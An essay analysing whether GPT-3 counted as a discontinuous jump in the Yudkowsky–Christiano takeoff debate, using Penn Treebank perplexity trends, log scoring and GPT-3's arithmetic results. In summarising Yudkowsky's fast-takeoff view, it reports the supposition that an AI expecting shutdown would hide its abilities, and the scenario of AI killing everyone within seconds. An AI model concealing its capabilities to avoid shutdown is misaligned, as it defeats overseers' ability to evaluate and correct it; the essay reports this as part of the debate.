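# GPT-3 as evidence in the 2021 debates over continuous and discontinuous AI takeoff

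## The 2021 exchange and what would count as a prediction

The debate over AI takeoff is about how AI will go from weaker than humans to far stronger than humans. On the continuous view, also called "gradual" or "slow", slightly weaker systems will have a large effect on the world before very powerful AI arrives. On the discontinuous or "fast" view, AI can go from a modest effect to an overwhelming one without such intermediate stages. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds the discontinuous view, and Paul Christiano, who thinks the continuous one is more likely, debated the question publicly and at length. Participants repeatedly cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in May 2020, as evidence. Some saw it as the next point on an old trend, and others as a leap in ability that nobody had foreseen.

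GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict what comes next in a text, but the training also produced a surprising ability to do other tasks. If a user typed a few English words with their French equivalents and then one more English word, the model would often continue with the right French word. Researchers call this few-shot learning, because the model does a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. Translation and arithmetic are downstream tasks, the tasks people care about, as opposed to text prediction itself. Researchers had tracked prediction error for years before GPT-3 but had a much shorter record of few-shot learning, and much of the 2021 dispute depends on which of these records one looks at.

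### The two positions

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) based the continuous view on two claims. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. He then made the view falsifiable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the debate, gives the companion claim that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, and puts the present doubling time at roughly 25 years.

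Doubling every 25 years means growing at just under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years means growing at 9%, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and in one year 100%. Christiano therefore expects several years of growth far outside modern experience before growth becomes explosive. He objects to the word "slow" because, in his view, AI changes the world earlier, relative to the arrival of superintelligence, than it does on the fast view. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the whole process to happen later. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

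Yudkowsky mainly expects world output to keep growing at about its ordinary rate (he used 5% a year) until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He expects no period of 30% growth before then, and no four-year doubling of output. Two of his reasons concern what outsiders could see. One is that regulation holds back useful but imperfect technology, so self-driving cars might work years before anyone is allowed to sell them, and their benefits would not show up in the output figures in time. The other is that an AI that expected its operators to switch it off would hide its abilities until it no longer needed to.

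His other reasons would hold even without regulators or deceptive machines. He denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees don't build spaceships. He also pointed to nuclear chain reactions, which grow or die out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. At a ratio of 0.999, the neutron population shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size after ten thousand generations; at 1.001, a ratio only 0.2% higher, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI will behave similarly, so he can accept that some underlying quantity changes smoothly and still expect a sudden jump in its effects on the world.

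Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce large gains in both. AI companies aim directly for usefulness and will take such gains as soon as they can. On self-improvement, he replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. If machines take over AI research, they should do so when they are about as fast as human researchers, with capability doubling in perhaps a year, then in six months, then in three. He saw no reason why they should overtake humans only once a doubling took seconds.

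A gradual takeoff would give warning and time to test systems just below human level and to involve governments. A sudden one would not, so the technical work of making AI safe would have to be done beforehand, without trial and error. This difference partly explains why the exchange was heated. It also explains why GPT-3 was attractive as evidence, since a real event seemed to offer a way to settle an argument over analogies.

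### From "Takeoff speeds" to the comment threads

The debate began before GPT-3. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had long written about the dangers of AI, debated the same subject in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual takeoff. Christiano defended the gradual view in his essay of 24 February 2018. He researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, and had worked on the safety of language models at OpenAI.

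GPT-3 appeared 27 months after the essay. Yudkowsky replied in detail 16 months after GPT-3, on 14 September 2021, when he went through the essay passage by passage on a Discord server and then argued with Christiano. Christiano had put his general view on record before the model existed. Yudkowsky's comments on GPT-3 that September, for instance that a whole range of abilities had seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, were made after the event, so he can be credited with foresight only for something he said before GPT-3 appeared.

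Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman joined the conversation on 20 and 21 September. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and had written a long report forecasting AI from trends in computing power. Shulman researched AI and its economics. He sided with Christiano on discontinuities and thought Yudkowsky overestimated regulation as an obstacle to automation, since the law already permits it in large parts of the economy, including factories, warehouses and software.

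Starting in November 2021, the participants published the logs on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the argument continued in the comments, where Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions for the prediction platform Metaculus, posted a graph of language-model scores on the Penn Treebank, an old standard text dataset, to argue that GPT-3 had come only a year or two early. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer who had studied GPT-3's output closely, replied that the graph left out everything interesting about the model.

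### Perplexity and bits per character

Barnett's graph used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each word before seeing it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the four words "The cat sat down" probabilities of 1/8, 1/64, 1/8 and 1/16, their product is 1/65,536. The fourth root of that is 1/16, so the perplexity is 16. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had 16 equally likely words to choose from. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

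Bits per character expresses the same kind of error in units of information. A probability of 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2; 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits and 1/16 to 4. The four words together add up to 3 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 16 bits. The sentence has 16 characters, including spaces, so the result is one bit per character. If a better model doubles the probability of every word, each word takes one bit fewer. The total then falls to 12 bits, the perplexity to 8 and the bits per character to 0.75.

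This conversion makes a graph of perplexity easy to misread. Halving the perplexity always saves one bit per word, so a fall from 160 to 80 is the same gain in information as a fall from 16 to 8, though it looks ten times as large on a linear axis. Scores on different texts also can't be compared directly, because some texts are harder to predict. Nor can we tell from either measure whether a model can add, since it might have improved its score by learning arithmetic or by learning which surnames are common in business news.

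### Counting a jump in years

Judging whether GPT-3 was a jump requires a unit, and the participants already had one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, had spent years collecting sudden advances in the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and measures its size in the years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If a measure has risen by 5 points a year and one invention adds 60 points, that is a discontinuity of 12 years.

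AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress and sorts them with thresholds of 10 and 100 years. It counts at least seven discontinuities of more than 10 years in the speed of travel across the Atlantic, including two of more than 100, and none above 10 in the performance of particle accelerators. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in a version revised the month before GPT-3 appeared, lists ten events with a robust jump of more than 100 years on at least one interesting measure, and 53 that were smaller or less robust. The extreme case is nuclear weapons, which the group, in a call for examples that Discover reported, put at about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the relative effectiveness of explosives.

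So large jumps do happen, but rarely. AI Impacts found no argument that convinced it that such a jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where the base rate is very low, though it considers the question open. Its list cannot settle the question, because Yudkowsky claims that AI will differ from most technologies.

The definition also leaves a lot to judgment, because somebody has to choose the measure and decide how to extend the old trend. Christiano faced this problem in the September conversations when he estimated how far ahead of trend DeepMind's Go programs had been. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength, and put the strongest program about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That made 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. He then adjusted for extra hardware and for the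 way self-play inflates ratings. His estimates in that discussion ran from five years to a final best guess of ten, which is the threshold AI Impacts uses. Yudkowsky worried that, with enough measures to choose from, somebody could always find one that made the result look predictable in hindsight. That seems to me a fair worry about GPT-3 too, though somebody could also find one that shows a sudden jump.

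### What a statement has to do to earn credit

A claim of foresight about GPT-3 has to rest on a statement that was public before the result appeared in May 2020, and that some possible result would have contradicted. The rival view must also have implied something different, or at least a different probability for the same outcome. Otherwise the statement may be right without helping us decide which view to believe. Ideally, the statement also comes with a date, a probability and an agreed way to settle it.

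When there is a probability, the log score does the rest. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened scores

S = log₂ p

The score is zero if the forecaster was certain of the outcome that occurred, and becomes more negative as p falls. The difference between two forecasters' scores, log₂(p_A / p_B), measures in bits how strongly the outcome favours A over B. Each bit should shift the odds between them by a factor of two.

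Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, had made predictions early in 2020. Both gave an 80% chance that prediction error would keep falling at its old rate. Ada gave a 60% chance that a new model would learn to add three-digit numbers from examples in its prompt, while Ben gave 15%.

| What happens | Ada's score | Ben's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls at the old rate | −0.32 | −0.32 | none |
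| The model learns to add | −0.74 | −2.74 | 2.00 bits for Ada |
| The model does not learn to add | −1.32 | −0.23 | 1.09 bits for Ben |

Ada and Ben both correctly expected the error to fall, so its fall does not favor one over the other. The addition shifts the odds between them by a factor of four because they disagreed about it. How impressive either event looks to a bystander does not affect these odds.

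By the same arithmetic, a vague forecaster loses ground to a specific one who is right. If Ben spreads his probability evenly over ten possible outcomes, he gives each 10%. Whenever Ada puts 50% on one of them and it occurs, she gains a factor of five on him, even though his view allowed for the result. In September 2021 Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky's position on coding assistants was that anything might happen, then Yudkowsky ought to lose a little credit every time the boring thing happened. In the comments he gave an example, prompted by a disagreement over the mathematics olympiad. On eight questions where he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12%, he would gain a factor of two if none of the events occurred, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did.

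The 2018 doubling claim does well on this test in principle. It was public, a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it would refute it, and Yudkowsky expects that or something worse. Its weakness is timing because, as Christiano noted, on Yudkowsky's view the evidence in Yudkowsky's favour arrives together with the end of the world. They looked for a prediction that could be settled sooner and considered a year of 10% growth in world output. Yudkowsky said his model did not rule it out, but that growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. Shulman proposed that a huge kink in the error curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would favour Yudkowsky's view if a local discovery caused it rather than a larger budget. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on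 his view but declined to predict it for the next three years in particular.

All of that came too late to bear on GPT-3, and world output could not have tested either view by May 2020. Using GPT-3 as evidence requires a further premise that ties takeoff to language models, such as that prediction error will stay on trend or that many abilities will arrive together. Hardly anyone assigned probabilities to such premises in advance. Without probabilities, we can still ask which outcome a statement favored and whether the other side favored a different one, but any precise score would be made up.

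## Was GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank trend?

Barnett argued this in November 2021, in the comments under Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the log of their September conversation. His graph came from a notebook of language-model results, and GPT-3 was the last dip in the graph. He accepted that the dip was a discontinuity but called it "not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. He used the Penn Treebank because it had a lot of good data, and he said other tasks showed basically the same pattern.

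Barnett's claim was narrower than it sounded to some readers. He enjoyed GPT-3's output and thought it revealed something about intelligence, but he denied that its measured performance had been unpredictable. He thought a competent observer extending the charts in 2018 would have expected a model that good only slightly later than it came, and that people in Christiano's camp had always allowed for small jumps of this kind.

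### What GPT-3 scored

The Penn Treebank is a small and rather odd body of text. NLP-progress' *Language modeling* describes the usual version, which has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. It is in lower case and has no punctuation. The letter N replaces every number, and a placeholder replaces any word outside the 10,000 most common. Researchers normally trained a model on the training text and reported its perplexity on the test text.

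OpenAI tested GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank without first training it on that dataset, which researchers call a zero-shot test, and measured a perplexity of 20.5. The best earlier zero-shot score was GPT-2's 35.8. Radford (2019) had introduced GPT-2 with record zero-shot results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets.

OpenAI chose the Penn Treebank largely by elimination. It left out four Wikipedia-related tests because GPT-3's training data contained them entirely, and the One Billion Word benchmark because the training data contained much of it. The Penn Treebank avoided this problem because it predates the modern internet. Barnett's remark that other tasks look the same is therefore hard to check for GPT-3, since OpenAI published no scores for it on the tests it left out.

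### Turning the fall into years

Barnett gave his answer without the working, but a public table of results allows a similar sum. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word* gives a date for each score, beginning with 78.4 in September 2014. Because equal gains in information divide perplexity by equal factors, the sum has to use logarithms:

yearly rate = log₂(P_start / P_end) / years between them

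years of progress = log₂(P_before / P_new) / yearly rate

Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 78.4 in September 2014 to 35.76 with GPT-2 in February 2019. That is a drop of 1.13 bits per word in 4.4 years, or about 0.255 bits a year. GPT-3 lowered perplexity by a further 0.80 bits, to 20.5, which would have taken 3.1 years at the earlier rate. It arrived 1.3 years after GPT-2, so it was about 1.9 years ahead of the trend. If the trend had continued, perplexity would have been 28.5 in May 2020 and would have reached 20.5 in the spring of 2022.

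Barnett's estimate of one or two years holds up on this baseline, and a longer baseline hardly changes it. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models*, a 2018 list of results, goes back to two scores from 2012, 124.7 and 98.3. If both are dated to the middle of that year, GPT-3 was 1.7 years early on a trend starting from the first score and 2.4 years early on one starting from the second.

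The choice of scale matters more. On a linear scale, perplexity fell by 9.6 points a year before GPT-3 and then by 15 points in 1.3 years, which puts GPT-3 less than four months ahead of the trend. But that trend would reach a perplexity of zero before the end of 2022, which is impossible because the minimum is 1. The logarithmic trend is more sensible, though it can't continue forever either, since nobody can predict ordinary prose perfectly.

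None of these figures comes near ten years, the lower of the two thresholds that AI Impacts uses. To be ten years ahead of the line in May 2020, a model would have needed a perplexity of about 5. One estimate of human perplexity is about 12, though it is for a different collection of text and the researchers who made it warned that it was unreliable. A ten-year discontinuity on this baseline would therefore have required a model that predicted text far better than people probably can, so GPT-3's failure to produce one is weak evidence about whether AI progress can be discontinuous.

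It is also unclear how the trend continued after GPT-3. OpenCodePapers lists results up to November 2023, none with a lower perplexity than GPT-3's. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best result by the end of 2024. Their median was 19.9, while extrapolating the earlier trend gave about 12.6. Metaculus annulled the question.

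### Two kinds of model on one line

The calculation above puts two kinds of model on the same trend line. Until 2018 the leaders were mostly small networks, many with about 24 million parameters, that learned from the Penn Treebank's training text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from other text. BERT-Large-CAS, an April 2019 model that scored 31.3, also learned partly from other text. OpenAI left it out of its comparison because the comparison covered only zero-shot results. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, at least 200,000 times as much text as the Penn Treebank contains for training.

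The smaller models could train on the collection's peculiar formatting, and the best of them used dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps adapting to the test text during testing. Despite these advantages, they had nearly stopped improving, with the best score among them improving only from 47.69 in November 2017 to 44.9 in September 2019. NLP-progress, whose table omits GPT-2, BERT-Large-CAS and GPT-3, lists a best score of only 42.9 for 2022.

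A newer network design does not explain the difference by itself. Transformer-XL, which used the same general design as GPT-2 but was trained only on the Penn Treebank, scored 54.55 in January 2019. GPT-2, which was much larger and trained on far more text, scored 35.76 a month later.

How early GPT-3 looks therefore depends on which results define ordinary progress:

| Earlier results used | Fall per year (bits per word) | Fall to GPT-3 (bits per word) | Years of progress | Years early |
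|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, Sept 2014 to GPT-2 | 0.255 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| All models, Sept 2014 to BERT-Large-CAS | 0.287 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Trained on the collection, Sept 2014 to Sept 2019 | 0.161 | 1.13 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Trained on the collection, Nov 2017 to Sept 2019 | 0.048 | 1.13 | 24 | 23 |

With the last baseline, GPT-3 easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But that baseline covers less than two years, and a nearly exhausted method is a poor guide to what the whole field would have done next. The baseline is also fragile because it depends on questionable dates. OpenCodePapers dates a result by when its paper was first posted, and one score of 46.34 is dated August 2017 even though the model builds on another from that November. Comparing only zero-shot models can't settle the question, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 are just two points, with no earlier rate for comparison.

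Barnett's line stays fairly straight because it includes GPT-2. Between September 2018, when the best score was 46.54, and May 2020, perplexity fell by 1.18 bits per word, and about a third of that fall came with GPT-2. Treating GPT-2 as part of the ordinary trend therefore counts the first part of the change as normal progress.

People who followed Penn Treebank perplexity before GPT-3 did not necessarily count models trained on other text. The Metaculus question *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* had a community forecast of 39.6 and resolved at 50.1, although GPT-2 had scored 35.76 in February 2019. The resolution matches the best 2019 model that was trained on the Penn Treebank and did not use dynamic evaluation, so the question apparently excluded models trained on outside text. A graph that followed this rule would not include GPT-3.

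### Gwern's objections

Gwern did not dispute the numbers. He granted for the sake of argument that OpenAI had advanced the trend by two years, and asked why anyone should care. He objected to Barnett's suggestion that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern replied that OpenAI had posted a paper without a blog post or even a tweet, and that much of the early reaction was disappointment. Barnett withdrew the word "marketing" and said he had mostly meant that OpenAI saw a chance to put a lot of computing power into language models and get two years ahead of everyone else.

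Gwern's wider complaint was that researchers had picked bits per character from a few thousand possible measures only after seeing that better scores went with better models. This is too strong for the Penn Treebank, since researchers had reported perplexity on it for years, Metaculus had asked about it, and OpenAI had used it for GPT-2. The complaint is stronger when applied to inferences from perplexity to takeoff. Gwern invented a dialogue with a forecaster who can extend the trend line as far as anyone likes but can't say at what score a model could break into computers, or how much money another 0.01 bits per character would earn. Before GPT-3, nobody had shown that smooth improvement on this measure meant smooth progress in hacking ability or earnings.

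Gwern also argued that a trend doesn't explain why it continues. He described progress as "stacked sigmoids", or S-shaped curves, in which each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If a new method starts to climb as the old one flattens, the sum of the two can look like a straight line. If no new method arrives, progress stops. His example was Go. Programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by sampling many possible continuations, had stagnated before DeepMind's AlphaGo, and in 2021 the pure versions were still far below human champions. A trend line drawn through them to AlphaGo afterwards would not explain where the neural networks that AlphaGo needed came from.

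The Penn Treebank results fit this description well. Models trained on the Treebank itself improved by about 0.23 bits per word a year until November 2017 and by about 0.05 a year over the next two years. Large models trained on outside text then produced the best results. The straight line in the combined data depended on these models.

A commenter called awenonian raised a good problem for the stacked-sigmoids picture. If methods arrived independently, a stronger one should sometimes come before a weaker one and push the trend line sharply upward. The rarity of such jumps would then suggest that something keeps progress gradual. The commenter suggested that a method's growth might depend on outside conditions such as available computing power, so a powerful method that appears too early stays weak for a while. Either way, a gradualist can reply that new methods have arrived regularly enough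 to make it reasonable to expect another. This defends the line as a forecast, but it means that Barnett's "ordinary progress" already includes the invention of new methods.

Gwern's remaining objection was that a small change in score could mean a large change in usefulness. On the Penn Treebank, he wrote, a model at 0.95 bits per character was a laughable toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless, and one at 0.80 was useful. At about five and a half characters per word, counting the space, GPT-2's perplexity converts to 0.94 bits per character and GPT-3's to 0.79. Gwern and Barnett were therefore comparing nearly the same two scores, but Barnett measured the gap in years and Gwern measured it by what the models could do.

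Another commenter, Vaniver, argued that to connect the two, a forecaster would need to know which level on the trend mattered. In Go, one could plot the trend in playing strength, draw a horizontal line at the level of human professionals, and predict roughly when machines would begin to win, even though the number of victories would jump. For language models, nobody knew where to draw the line. Vaniver gave the example of revenue, which would stay at zero until perplexity reached some unknown level that made a model worth selling. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that gradualists have never denied this. He expected the revenue curve to look continuous from then on, and Vaniver agreed on that narrower point.

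### Defending the smooth measure

Christiano thought Gwern was attacking a straw man, since people usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about, not just perplexity. He agreed that the excitement came from real surprise at how smart large language models seemed. He thought the interesting claim was that scaling trends would continue where pessimists, relying on weak arguments, had expected them to break. Gwern had similarly written that GPT-3 had an impact because it showed that the trends did continue. As Barnett pointed out, it is odd to count a continued trend against people who advise extrapolating trends. The continued trend counts against the pessimists, including Yudkowsky only to the extent that he shared their expectation.

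One commenter also defended bits per character itself, describing it as a continuous version of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. A model that predicts human text perfectly must capture whatever makes it human, and weaker models can be scored on how close they come. On this account, the measure had a rationale decades before GPT-3. The commenter compared it with transistor density, from which people could not have predicted when the iPhone would appear but could tell that more surprises were coming.

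This partly answers the charge that researchers chose the measure in hindsight. It does not provide Vaniver's horizontal line, and the commenter did not claim that it did. Gwern accepted that perplexity could show when a model had reached human level, but he objected to relying on it before then, when a forecast would be useful.

Some evidence connected perplexity with other abilities. A reply in the thread cited Google's work on a chatbot, which found a nearly linear relation between perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* later fitted accuracy on GPT-3's benchmark tasks against prediction error, in eleven categories, and extrapolated the fits to better models. Such fits can turn a forecast of error into a forecast of accuracy on a known test, but they help much less with an ability that has no test yet or on which every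 earlier model scored near zero.

Edouard Harris added that an ability may improve continuously with model size and still surprise people, because developers increase model size in large steps. A single step can take a model from the bottom of an S-curve to halfway up, as he thought had happened with arithmetic. Models of intermediate sizes would show the points in between, so the jump is partly a result of how developers space their releases, though people would still experience it as a jump when the larger model came out.

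Tamay Besiroglu asked why Gwern dismissed straight-line trends over time when he seemed content with ones over computing power. OpenAI trained models of eight sizes and found that prediction error followed the expected curve, with only small deviations, as computing power rose. But if a developer suddenly spends a hundred times as much on computing power, its model can fall exactly on that curve and still appear years earlier than the trend over time predicts.

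### Does a jump on any important measure count?

Commenters had already argued about this in 2020. One called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress, since OpenAI had noticed a law relating error to scale and then checked that it still held. He thought any discontinuity would have to come from the amount spent, and he saw none there. Another replied that the relevant test was how far and how quickly GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity, not whether it fit the law. A third recalled that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities had come from sudden investment.

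Later research supports the emphasis on spending. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and Wikitext, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. It estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given score about every eight months, and that growth in computing power contributed even more to overall performance. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, so the decimals in any calculation of years of progress are unreliable.

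A sudden increase in spending may also look small when measured in years of progress. The commenter who thought GPT-3 was continuous imagined a secret American project costing a trillion dollars, 10,000 times the roughly hundred million dollars that leading AI projects cost. Computing power for the largest training runs had been growing so fast that he estimated the jump at slightly under four years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' threshold. In such a fast-moving field, a model could change what AI can do very abruptly and still not count as a discontinuity.

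The commenter who had pointed to sudden investment also proposed a broader test. There is no single measure that matters, he argued, so a jump on any "strategically significant" dimension should count. GPT-3 might be continuous in perplexity and discontinuous in reasoning, common sense or writing code. This is a sensible answer to the objection that perplexity misses what people care about, but it makes discontinuities easier to find by chance. If any one measure has a 2% probability of showing a ten-year jump, and someone examines 40 independent measures, the probability of finding at least one is

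1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Real measures are not independent, because a model that improves at one language task usually improves at others, so the true figure would be lower. The 2% is only an illustration, and AI Impacts' record can't replace it with a measured rate. *I. The search for discontinuities* reports that the group's study of 37 technological trends found ten jumps of more than a century and another five of ten to a hundred years. But AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the search began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, so the sample will contain more jumps than technology in general.

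The broader test is still somewhat selective, because the person who proposed it did not think GPT-3 passed. He agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any strategically significant dimension, since it seemed to continue the trend of the earlier GPT models, including in spending. To apply the test fairly, someone would have to list the important dimensions before the model appeared and record the earlier rate of progress on each. That record existed for perplexity, but the participants had no agreed scale for measuring progress in reasoning or common sense.

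## Did anyone foresee what GPT-3 could do?

Nobody in the 2021 thread could point to a forecast of what GPT-3 could do. Gwern asked Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that a model with about 1.5 billion parameters would behave as GPT-2 did, and that another tenfold increase in size would bring few-shot learning. Barnett answered "No", but said this was far more specific than the question he had been discussing, which was whether some model would reach roughly GPT-3's measured level of performance. He added that people make very few specific predictions about such things, and that he had been writing Metaculus questions to change that.

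In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Gwern claimed that GPT-3 showed abilities nobody had predicted, on tasks that the Penn Treebank doesn't measure. Another commenter put the claim more carefully, saying that steady progress on a benchmark seems to turn into sudden progress in a model's abilities, including dangerous ones. Barnett called this a reasonable thesis and apologised for missing it, if it was what Gwern had meant.

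An average can hide a new ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the error on those answers falls from 10 bits in one model to zero in the next. The average error falls by only 0.001 bits per token, too little to notice on a graph. Gwern believed that the smooth perplexity curve was an average over hundreds or thousands of S-curves of this kind. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) gives a similar intuitive account of training, in which a model first learns the correlations that occur all the time and then rarer, more complex ones.

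Some people had foreseen the general direction. Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis* describes an old idea, held by a few neural network pioneers and some later researchers, that networks of simple units will keep becoming more intelligent as computing power allows larger ones. GPT-3 fits this idea well, but the idea does not specify which tasks a network will learn, at what size, or when. If GPT-3 had failed at everything, a believer could have said that it was still too small.

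Barnett argued that the lack of specific forecasts would damage gradualism only if gradualists had been making predictions about GPT-3's abilities, for instance that they were very unlikely to appear soon, and he had not seen any. Edouard Harris knew of none either, but he argued that being able to predict a model's abilities from its size would be extremely valuable, so if gradualists had not tried, it was probably because their view could not produce such predictions. He allowed that OpenAI had made an approximate prediction by betting heavily on size. Still, a forecaster who gives no probability gets no log score, good or bad, and this applies to gradualism's critics too. Yudkowsky wrote in the thread that picking the right milestone in advance is much harder than identifying it in hindsight.

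### What GPT-3 could add

Arithmetic was the clearest case of a new ability. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports ten arithmetic tests. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got the following right:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |

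GPT-3 also solved a significant fraction of four- and five-digit problems, two-digit multiplications and short expressions with brackets. The paper describes a "significant jump" in these results between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the full 175-billion-parameter model. Gwern had asked about the first tenfold increase beyond GPT-2. The 13-billion model was about nine times GPT-2's size, so most of the jump came after the increase Gwern had asked about. Someone who had correctly predicted few-shot learning might still have expected arithmetic to appear in a smaller model than it did.

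OpenAI drew the numbers at random. There are 10,000 possible pairs of numbers below 100 and a million pairs below 1,000, so a model could memorise the first set much more easily. Some of GPT-3's arithmetic ability does seem closer to recall than to calculation. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, reports that language models are much better at arithmetic on numbers that appear often in text. GPT-3 generally did badly on large numbers but could do a sum such as 12345678 + 87654321.

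Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reported a different measurement on the same family of models, the loss on the correct answer, which is lower when a model gives that answer more probability. This loss improved smoothly with size, but the models' behaviour still went through phases. When the researchers asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models put no significant probability on either name. Larger models identified the question as being about presidents but put most of their probability on George Washington both times. Only even larger models got both right.

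A model's loss can fall smoothly while its answer changes abruptly. Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, give John Adams a probability of 10%, 30%, 45% and 55% of being the second president, and give Washington the rest. The loss on the correct answer falls steadily, from 3.3 bits to 1.7, 1.2 and 0.9. If each model prints the more probable name, the first three wrongly answer Washington and the fourth correctly answers Adams. Someone could have seen the change coming from the first three models' losses, but not from their answers alone, which were identical.

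The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens may also have delayed its ability to do arithmetic. *Language Model Behavior* notes that GPT-3's fixed vocabulary splits large numbers unpredictably. A commenter on Finnveden's extrapolation post thought this explained the whole jump in arithmetic, because a model must work out which digits each token stands for before it can add them, and the addition itself is straightforward. The commenter predicted that writing numbers as separate digits would give smoother curves and let much smaller models match GPT-3.

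Much smaller models can now do simple addition without special training in arithmetic. Among the models *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested, LLaMA 3 8B scored 100%, OLMo 2 7B 99% and Gemma 2 9B 98.5%, though on a different set of sums from OpenAI's. These models have roughly a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. Only Gemma reads digits one at a time, while the other two have tokens for longer pieces such as "147". Since those two could add without separate digits, the results don't confirm the commenter's explanation.

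A good answer to Gwern would have had to predict training methods as well as model size, because the size at which an ability appears depends on how developers train their models. A forecaster who had said in 2018 that reliable addition needs about 100 billion parameters would have looked brilliant in 2020 and wrong a few years later.

### A steep curve seen at a few sizes

Some invented numbers show how Harris's explanation of arithmetic would work, in which one large step in size takes a model well up a continuous S-curve. Let N be a model's size in billions of parameters, and suppose its accuracy at three-digit addition follows

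accuracy = 1 / (1 + (70/N)^1.5)

This curve gives 80% at GPT-3's size, which matches the real result. Everything else about it is only an illustration.

| Parameters | Accuracy on the invented curve |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2's size) | 0.3% |
| 13 billion | 7% |
| 26 billion | 18% |
| 52 billion | 39% |
| 104 billion | 64% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

No doubling of model size adds more than about 25 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who saw every row would describe fast but orderly progress, while someone who saw only GPT-2 and GPT-3 would see a model that can't add followed by one that can. OpenAI's smaller models were fairly close together in size, but there were none between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the widest gap in the series fell where arithmetic improved most.

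This shows only that the jump is compatible with a continuous curve. A discontinuous step from 7% to 80% at exactly 100 billion parameters would have produced the same scores at the sizes OpenAI trained. Distinguishing between the two would require results from models of intermediate sizes.

A forecaster with a large enough test might have seen the rise coming from the results of smaller models. On the invented curve, a model of GPT-2's size gets about 3 sums in 1,000 right, and one half that size gets about 1. Nobody would extrapolate from so few correct answers. With 100,000 sums, the scores would be about 313 and 111, and the trend would be clear. Part of the apparent flat line at zero may therefore come from tests too small to detect slow improvement. But the forecaster would have to decide to test addition on models that can hardly do it, and would have to rule out lucky guesses.

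If nobody built the models in between, it may not matter for takeoff that they would have shown a smooth curve. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a similar point in a comment that *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces. She usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it. GPT-3's arithmetic looks like a real candidate by that standard, regardless of the shape of the underlying curve.

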